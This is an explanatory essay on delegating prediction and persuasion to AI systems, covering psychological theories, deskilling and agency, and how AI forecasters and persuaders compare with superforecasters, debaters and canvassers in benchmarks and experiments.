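# Handing prediction and persuasion to machines: effects on human skill, judgement and agency

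## Prediction, persuasion and what it means to hand them over

Prediction means forming an expectation about something that has not happened yet. Persuasion means changing what another person thinks, usually by giving reasons. Everyone does both every day, and some people, such as weather forecasters, intelligence analysts, barristers and campaigners, do one or the other for a living. By late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast world events about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate in open forecasting tournaments. They also change minds more effectively than expert human persuaders in text conversations. Both services are cheap and take seconds, so anyone who wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold, or needs to talk a reluctant landlord into repairs, can pass the job to a chatbot.

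Delegation means letting a machine do all or part of a mental task that a person would otherwise do. Whether it harms the person's skill and judgement depends on what the task involves, which parts the machine does, and how much the person needed the practice. Psychologists have theories of what prediction and persuasion are for, and these are a reasonable place to start.

### Minds that look ahead

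For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained behaviour by the past. Behaviourists appealed to habits formed by earlier rewards, and Freud's followers to childhood conflicts. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) proposed instead that prospection, the mental representation of possible futures, is central to perception, memory, emotion and action. On their account, a mind holds a branching set of conditionals of the form "if I do X, then Y", attaches a value to each, and chooses among them. It draws on the past for information but is not driven by it. The four researchers later expanded the paper into a book, *Homo Prospectus*, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Great Expectations*, and the view now goes by that name.

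Much of the evidence comes from the kind of animal experiments that behaviourists used. Karl Lashley trained rats to turn left for food, then destroyed the part of the brain they needed for turning left. If training had built a habit of movement, the rats should have stalled at the junction, but they turned 270 degrees to the right. A later experiment tested the behaviourist theory against the theory that animals act on expectations. Animals heard a tone, followed five seconds later by a shock they could escape by jumping a barrier, and they soon learned to jump when they heard the tone. Behaviourists held that the tone had become frightening and that silencing it rewarded the jump. If so, the jumping should eventually have stopped, because animals that always jumped in time were never shocked again and their fear of the tone should have faded. If the animals instead expected jumping to prevent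 the shock, every jump would confirm the expectation and they should have kept jumping. They were still jumping after hundreds of trials.

Seligman and colleagues describe the learning behind this as a loop: expect, observe, detect the discrepancy, correct the expectation, expect again. The expectation has to come first, because without it there is no error to learn from. People also seem to spend a lot of time forming expectations. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) report from their own data that people think about the future two or three times as much as about the past.

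A published response, *Prospection by Any Other Name?* (2013), agrees that prospection is important but denies that psychologists had neglected it. It also objects to inferring free will from prospection, since thinking about the future is fully consistent with deterministic and automatic mental processes. Seligman and his co-authors answered in their *Reply to Comments* that their framework presupposes neither determinism nor its opposite. The objection is still a useful warning against treating every forecast a person makes as an exercise of freedom.

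The theory also covers much more than anyone is likely to delegate. In Seligman and colleagues' account, most prospection is unconscious and continuous, like a footballer's sense of where a pass will land. Forecasting next year's inflation, by contrast, is slow, explicit and remote from the forecaster's own actions. Someone who gets such forecasts from a machine still anticipates traffic, the weather and what colleagues will do. The theory does not settle whether practice at explicit forecasting improves this everyday kind.

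### Reasoning as argument

Mercier and Sperber offer a corresponding theory for persuasion in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They suggest that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and assessing arguments among people. This would explain why people do badly on simple logic problems but defend their first hunches ingeniously, which is odd if reasoning exists to improve an individual's beliefs. They distinguish reasoning from inference in general, which is any process that yields new beliefs from old ones and is mostly unconscious. In reasoning, a person is aware of both the conclusion and the reasons for accepting it.

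In their evolutionary account, communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it, and listeners who believed everything would be easy to exploit. So listeners check how far to trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker who cannot rely on trust can instead argue, starting from premises the listener accepts and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be hard to reconcile with them. Exchanging arguments lets people share information that neither side would have accepted on trust.

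If this is right, people should reason better in a dispute than alone. The best-known evidence is the Wason selection task, in which participants see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of participants get it right alone, but in groups the share reached 80%. The transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only once argument had thoroughly convinced them, so deference to the cleverest member does not explain the gain.

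Mercier and Sperber explain confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own side, in the same way. It hinders a person seeking the truth alone, but is much less of a handicap to an advocate whose opponent will raise the objections. People asked to defend a view rarely anticipate counterarguments, yet when researchers presented mock jurors with a verdict other than their own, nearly all the jurors found arguments against it. The arrangement works badly when everyone already agrees, because each member adds reasons that nobody challenges and opinion hardens.

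Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, as Mercier and Sperber claim, but objects that people now also use it for reflective thinking and for decisions with serious consequences. Mercier and Sperber do not deny that reasoning has other benefits, but they rank argument first. If reasoning is almost entirely for argument, someone who has a machine write their case mainly loses chances for other people to test their reasons. If Evans is right, they may also get worse at making decisions alone. Evolutionary history cannot settle this because it does not show how much practice people need to maintain an ability.

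### The parts of each task

Forecasting has six parts, and a person can delegate any of them separately. Suppose a government minister is in trouble over her expenses.

1. *Posing the question.* "Is she finished?" has no clear answer. "Will she leave office by 31 December?" does.
2. *Finding a base rate*, the frequency of the outcome in similar cases. If 6 of 20 ministers in comparable scandals left office, the base rate is 30%.
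3. *Gathering evidence.* A coalition partner has publicly demanded that she go.
4. *Updating.* If such demands are three times as common in scandals that end in departure as in those that do not, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, or about 56%.
5. *Committing to a number.* The forecaster writes down 56%, where a commentator might say "quite possible" and be safe either way.
6. *Learning from the result.* In January the forecaster compares the number with what happened, and over many forecasts corrects whatever was going wrong.

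Posing the question gets the least attention. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner recalls that when he toured with *Superforecasting*, the book he wrote with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, audiences never asked where the questions came from. He gives the example of someone asking, on 1 September 2001, whether there would be major terrorist attacks in the United States within six months. Any sensible answer would have been a very low probability and of little use, but asking the question showed a better grasp of the situation than most people had.

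Persuading has five parts. A nurse who wants her ward to change its night rota has to *settle her own view*, including how sure she is that the change would help. She has to *model the listener* by working out what the ward manager believes, wants and worries about. Then she must *find reasons* that start from there, and *answer objections* about cost or cover. Finally, she has to *stand behind the claim*. Her name is on the proposal, and she will have to explain herself if the new rota fails. According to Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, Mercier and Sperber argue in their later book that people give reasons to justify themselves as well as to argue, because they care what others think of them. If a machine drafts the proposal, the nurse still has to answer for it, even if she could not reconstruct the argument.

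### Offloading, deskilling and agency

Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define cognitive offloading as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and programming a phone to give a reminder. Delegating to an AI system is a recent form of this old and often useful habit. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a paper on learners who use AI assistants, notes that offloading can free attention for the main goal and even improve memory for new material. It does harm when people offload the work that was meant to build their skill. An editor who asks a chatbot how often ministers survive scandals may lose nothing, because he only wants the figure, but a trainee analyst who asks the same question misses practice in finding it. Offloading is also different from cognitive surrender, Shaw and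 Nave's term for adopting a machine's answer as one's own with little or no checking.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) describe it as a gradual and partial decline through lack of practice. Failure to acquire an ability is harder to notice because the person has no earlier skill level to compare against. Natali and colleagues (2025), writing about medicine, call this upskilling inhibition. Trainees whose AI system keeps supplying the answer may miss the difficult cases from which they would have learned to diagnose. Evidence for either kind of deskilling has to come from how well people do the task without the machine. Researchers can compare that performance with the same person's earlier results or with people who never had the machine. Putting in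 less effort while using the machine is not the same as deskilling and may be sensible.

Plenty of deskilling does no lasting harm. Gunpowder put archers out of work and printing did the same to copyists, as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM notes, and few people now want to reverse either change. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, explains this by distinguishing skills from capacities. Hunting, basket-weaving and coding are skills, and losing one can free time for others, as when an adult leaves long division to a calculator. Capacities are the more general abilities to know and reason, create, form relationships and exert one's will, and they include judging for oneself. Ferdman holds that losing a capacity is always a cause for worry, because using such capacities well is part of living a good life. On this view, standing on the summit of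 Everest is valuable because one has climbed it, so arriving by helicopter would not have the same value.

A person without the capacity to judge cannot tell when the machine is wrong. This is a more practical reason to value that capacity, and it applies even to readers who care only about correct answers and will not be persuaded by the helicopter example.

The distinction between skills and capacities is hard to apply, because people exercise the capacity for judgement only through particular skills, such as judging diagnoses, essays, job candidates or forecasts. Ferdman describes capacities as growing through slow practice, mistakes and the example of others who value them. It seems to follow that a person can safely give up one such skill while the rest keep the capacity in use, and that the danger lies in giving up most of them together. A general-purpose chatbot might bring that about,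 though a printing press could not. This remains an inference, because experiments mostly measure one skill at a time. Within forecasting and persuasion, looking up a base rate is plainly a skill, while deciding what one believes, which determines both the forecaster's number and the persuader's starting point, is much closer to a capacity.

Agency here means the capacity to form one's own judgements and aims and to act on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this autonomy and divides it into authenticity, which is having values and motives that do not result from manipulation or deception, and agency in a narrower sense, which is being able and free to carry out one's choices. It also notes that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI. The broad sense is more useful here because a persuasive machine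 can alter a person's aims and a forecasting machine can supply the judgements the person acts on.

Delegating does not in itself reduce agency, since executives delegate to their staff and keep theirs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a workable test of whether users can still deliberate and evaluate outcomes, and whether they still have opportunities to develop the relevant skills. An investor who finds a flaw in a machine's forecast and overrules it easily passes the first part. To pass the second, she must still be able to do this after ten years of reading machine forecasts.

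### Keeping score

The standard measure of a probability forecast goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Write the forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version counts "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

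Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and announces f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The announcement doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25.

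Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but it can be easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell one day from another. A forecaster who can sort the days into equal halves, with a 10% chance of rain in one half and 50% in the other, is just as well calibrated and gets a better score, 0.17. Differences in Brier scores are usually small like this, and they are meaningful only if both forecasters have answered the same large set of questions. Brier scores also don't measure skill at coming up with the questions.

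Researchers usually measure persuasion by the attitude shift. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and researchers subtract the average change in a control group from the average change in the persuasion group. Suppose average agreement with raising the retirement age goes from 40 to 52 among people who discussed it with a machine, and from 40 to 43 among people who chatted about something else. The attitude shift is 12 − 3 = 9 points. That average could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, and a rating taken straight after the conversation doesn't show how long the change will last.

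An attitude shift also lacks the outside check that events provide for a forecast. A conversation that moves people nine points towards a falsehood gets the same score as one that moves them nine points towards the truth. One partial remedy is to vary the quality of the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo did in a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe. Participants heard strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final-year university exam. Those who would be directly affected by the exam responded much more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones, which is some evidence that they were weighing what they heard.

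## How machine forecasters work and how they compare with the best people

A machine forecaster is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, plus a program that makes it do research before it gives a forecast. The program can be very simple. Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, runs its own bots by giving a model the question, a summary of recent news and a short set of instructions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model to give the status quo extra weight, because the world usually changes slowly. Then the model states a probability.

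One of these simple bots won Metaculus's bot tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. Stronger systems tend to do more research and to forecast the same question several times. In autumn 2025, 86% of the winning bots combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses.

### From a question to a probability

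Cassi AI, a forecasting company, has one of the strongest systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works. The system first generates sub-questions and search queries. If the question is whether a minister will leave office by 31 December, one sub-question might be whether her coalition partner has set a deadline. The system then retrieves articles and discards old or irrelevant ones. Several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

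The hedge fund Bridgewater has published much more about its own system. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage of the system improved the Brier score, mostly using a set of 498 past questions.

Ten copies of the same language model first research the question independently, each reading the results of one search before choosing its next query. Without news, the forecasts scored 0.123 (lower is better). Three queries written in advance reduced that to 0.117, and free searching reduced it to 0.114. Search matters much more for very recent events, because a model has almost no information about what happened after its training data ends. In August 2025 the researchers ran the system on live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On the 64 markets that closed within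 days, the system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it, which is worse than always saying 50%.

Earlier studies had found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude search methods and partly to showing models the market price, which already reflects much of the news.

The system averages ten runs because a single run is unreliable and may miss a key article or settle on the wrong base rate. Single runs had an average Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.114 for the mean of ten forecasts (lower is better). Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. If one run gives 0% and another gives 100%, their scores average 0.5 whatever the outcome, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Most of the gain comes from the first five runs.

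When the researchers asked a model to read all ten forecasts and choose the best, or to write a better one, the results were worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor with a narrower job improved on the average. It looks for points on which the ten forecasts differ, such as the base rate, and searches for evidence to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast only if the supervisor rates its confidence as high, and otherwise keeps the average. This brought the score to 0.1125.

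The last stage corrects a habit of hedging. Language models pull their forecasts towards 50%, so an event with a real chance of 85% may come out at 60%. Alur and colleagues think this probably comes from the stage of training in which human ratings shape a model's answers. Their report gives this formula for combining n forecasts p₁ to pₙ and pushing the result away from 50%:

log( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ) = (d / n) × [ log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) + … + log( pₙ / (1 − pₙ) ) ]

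Here p̂ is the corrected probability, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and d sets the strength of the correction. The researchers took d = √3, about 1.73, from earlier theoretical work rather than tuning it to their own test. By this stage the system has already merged its forecasts into one, so n is 1 and the formula multiplies the log odds by 1.73, a version of a standard method called Platt scaling. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% does not change.

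The complete system scored 0.1076. The correction helps only because the models' forecasts are too close to 50%. When an event does not happen, the correction worsens the score of a 70% forecast from 0.49 to 0.66, so it would hurt the average score of a forecaster whose 70% forecasts already came true 70% of the time.

These systems take over four of the six parts of forecasting described earlier: finding the base rate, gathering evidence, updating and committing to a number. People still write the question, and the systems' designers do much of the learning from results, since they decide which searches and corrections to keep.

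### ForecastBench

The superforecasters who answered the same 498 questions scored 0.1110, slightly worse than Bridgewater's system. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15), so the difference is not statistically significant by the conventional 5% threshold.

However, a machine tested on past questions may find the answers in its search results. The researchers set their search service to exclude anything published after July 2024, but it still returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live feed on a web page. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information in this way, too few to change their system's score much. Another model they tried seemed to perform best, but they then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

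The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, also points out that any fixed set of questions goes out of date as newer models learn the answers. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites; one was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions.

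Since March 2026 the benchmark has reported results on a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define this Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster would get it by saying 68.9% for every event that happened and 31.1% for every event that didn't. The score is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. Someone who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that didn't would be on the right side every time but would score only 51. When the index was introduced, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9, so 68.9 would have fallen between them.

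AI systems have caught up with superforecasters faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's central estimates. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and the Institute projected parity for late 2026. In March 2026 it moved the projection to May 2027, with a wide margin of error. In July it reported that several systems had probably reached parity.

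That finding rests on one-sided p-values for the gap between each system and the superforecasters: 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but superforecasters could still be slightly better, since a small real gap could also produce a p-value of 0.14. The evidence of parity is strongest for Cassi's system, which was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

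### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. Each season, a team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions as the bots over the same period, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then scores the teams head-to-head on each question. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

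| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress on the professionals for a year, then closed almost the whole gap by the next comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the two teams finished 0.26 points apart in the latest season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least that far apart. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

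Bots seem to forecast better in teams than alone. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots does not help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

The spring results are also a check on ForecastBench, because Cassi entered both. On the 99 questions that Metaculus put to both bots and professionals, Cassi's bot came 14th in the individual ranking, below all ten professionals. That is probably lower than someone who had seen only the ForecastBench ranking would have expected, although 99 questions leave a lot of room for luck and Cassi improved its system over the year.

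The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting tournament with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. He also works with Preseen.

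Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. The results so far fit their view, but they would look the same if machines were passing the human level and still improving.

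### Objections to the comparison

Within weeks of the July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human record that stopped in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Experiments have found that teams of forecasters beat individuals.

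The benchmark partly makes up for the missing teamwork by using the median of several superforecasters' answers to each question. Because the human forecasts are old, people and machines have answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so that forecasters get credit only for beating the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the superforecasters' mix of questions had distorted their adjusted score and found almost no effect. However, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, compared with as many as 3,076 for AI entries.

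Metaculus's results are a better answer, since its professionals' forecasts are up to date and cover the same questions as the bots'. Good Judgment cited those contests too, saying the professionals were leading "by a large margin". That was true in 2025 but not in either 2026 season. Metaculus also combines individual forecasts, so neither contest has tested machines against superforecasters who argue with one another and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment thinks that if the round repeats the old design, its human forecasts will go out of date too.

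A more serious suspicion is that the machines are copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted that price as their forecast would score 70.9 on market questions. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, so most of the apparent skill on this half of the benchmark comes from the market prices.

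The forecasters at the top of the table, however, did better than they could have by copying market prices. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. Copying even the fresher price from the day the forecast was due would have scored only 72.3. Bridgewater's system also beat the market on ForecastBench's market questions, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.085 with all market prices hidden from it, and the prices alone scored 0.096.

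On a harder set of heavily traded markets, the market price scored 0.111 and Bridgewater's system scored 0.126, where lower is better. But a blend of about two-thirds price and one-third machine forecast scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price lacked. The Financial Times got a less favourable result when it tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, that system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers.

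With hundreds of entries, some will also look good by luck. Dominus found that after a standard correction for running 527 tests, no entry had demonstrably beaten the price. Taken separately, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) had beaten it. Dominus argues that these two can be considered separately because other people had named them weeks earlier. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The Institute had singled out Cassi's system for coming top, largely on the same questions, and the top entry among hundreds has usually had some luck.

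Scores from different months are not comparable either. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, when the nearest AI entry scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, though their forecasts had not changed. The benchmark rescales everyone's score as new questions come in, and the newer questions had been harder for the markets to predict.

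Together, the two contests suggest that machine forecasters and the best people are most likely about equally accurate on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus results are the better evidence, because market prices and old human forecasts do not affect them in the same way as they affect the other contest's results.

### Questions that machines handle less well

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a clear answer and a near deadline. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and answered 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who read the same sources can make the same mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

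Current evidence also does not show that language models are more accurate than specialised statistical models at extending a series of numbers, such as electricity demand, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In one study the paper cites, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

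Decision-makers often want *conditional* forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, how likely is a minister's party to lose the spring election if she resigns? Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to thought machines were still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts and would improve gradually. They are working on a new benchmark, but companies already offer conditional forecasts as a feature. Bridgewater's published results do not cover them.

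Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to decide what to do. Ministers tend to resign when their party is already in trouble, so the party might well be more likely to lose if the minister resigns, even if her resignation would win back some votes. The prime minister needs a *causal* forecast of how the resignation itself would change the party's chances. Prediction markets cannot supply one because they can pay out only on observable events, and if she resigns, nobody can observe how the party would have done had she stayed.

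Machines might get closer by making many conditional forecasts. A system could estimate the election result with and without the resignation at each level of party popularity, then do the same for the state of the economy and other influences. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person about but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the list includes the factors that matter. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find out with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They could then score causal forecasts against a known answer, though skill at predicting a game may not carry over to politics.

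Alexander reports that the best forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, but these questions all depend on how fast one technology improves, so one wrong assumption could explain most of them. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think there is a problem.

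## How machine persuasion compares with skilled human persuaders

Machines have a clear lead over people in persuasion by text, whereas the best machines and the best people are about level in forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of persuasion, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing the design and planned main analysis before collecting any data.

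In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The software randomly assigned each person a human or an AI persuader and did not reveal which. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. The researchers compared attitude shifts with those in a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and had instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

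### Amateurs, debaters and canvassers

The weakest human opponents were 132 online workers with no particular experience of persuading. Because forecasting tournaments had found superforecasters, the researchers also held a persuasion tournament. It began with 1,154 people, and 87 of the top performers then competed against the AI.

The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters picked the ten proposals they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. In every group except the first, the best persuader could win £1,000.

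| Human persuaders | Number | Their attitude shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Skill clearly helped the humans, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the random laypeople did. But the tournament's top performers came close to the debaters, so some people seem to persuade well without years of training.

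An average could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which guards against mistaking luck for skill but might understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance.

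AI also persuaded more opponents. Among participants who initially disagreed with the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, although people who have just been persuaded may rate everything highly.

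### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. They first coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point.

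After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. The attitude shift they produced rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still shifted attitudes by 4.1 points more than they did.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The limited version had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target average of 51 words. Because models are bad at keeping to word limits, the researchers reset the target each day to bring the overall average back to 51. If replies had averaged 61 words halfway through, for example, the target for the rest would have been 41.

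Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The researchers think the unrestricted AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a significant advantage.

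The number of claims does not fully explain the tie, however. Even after a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI making 12. Their claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average. Slowing the AI also gave listeners an extra minute and a half between messages to think of objections. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra time from that of shorter messages.

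AI has clearly surpassed people at finding relevant facts and writing them up quickly. The best debaters were about as persuasive as AI when it was held to the same length and pace, so people may still be as good as AI at choosing what to say in fifty words. Outside an experiment, though, nobody would limit AI to a human pace.

In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported taking a more personal approach, relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. The experiments also left out two of the five parts of persuading described earlier. Persuaders did not have to decide what they themselves thought of the proposals, and nobody could hold them to account afterwards.

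### What makes a model persuasive

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined where this ability comes from. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 extra points of attitude shift. Personalisation, such as telling the model the listener's initial opinion, age or politics, added less than half a point on average.

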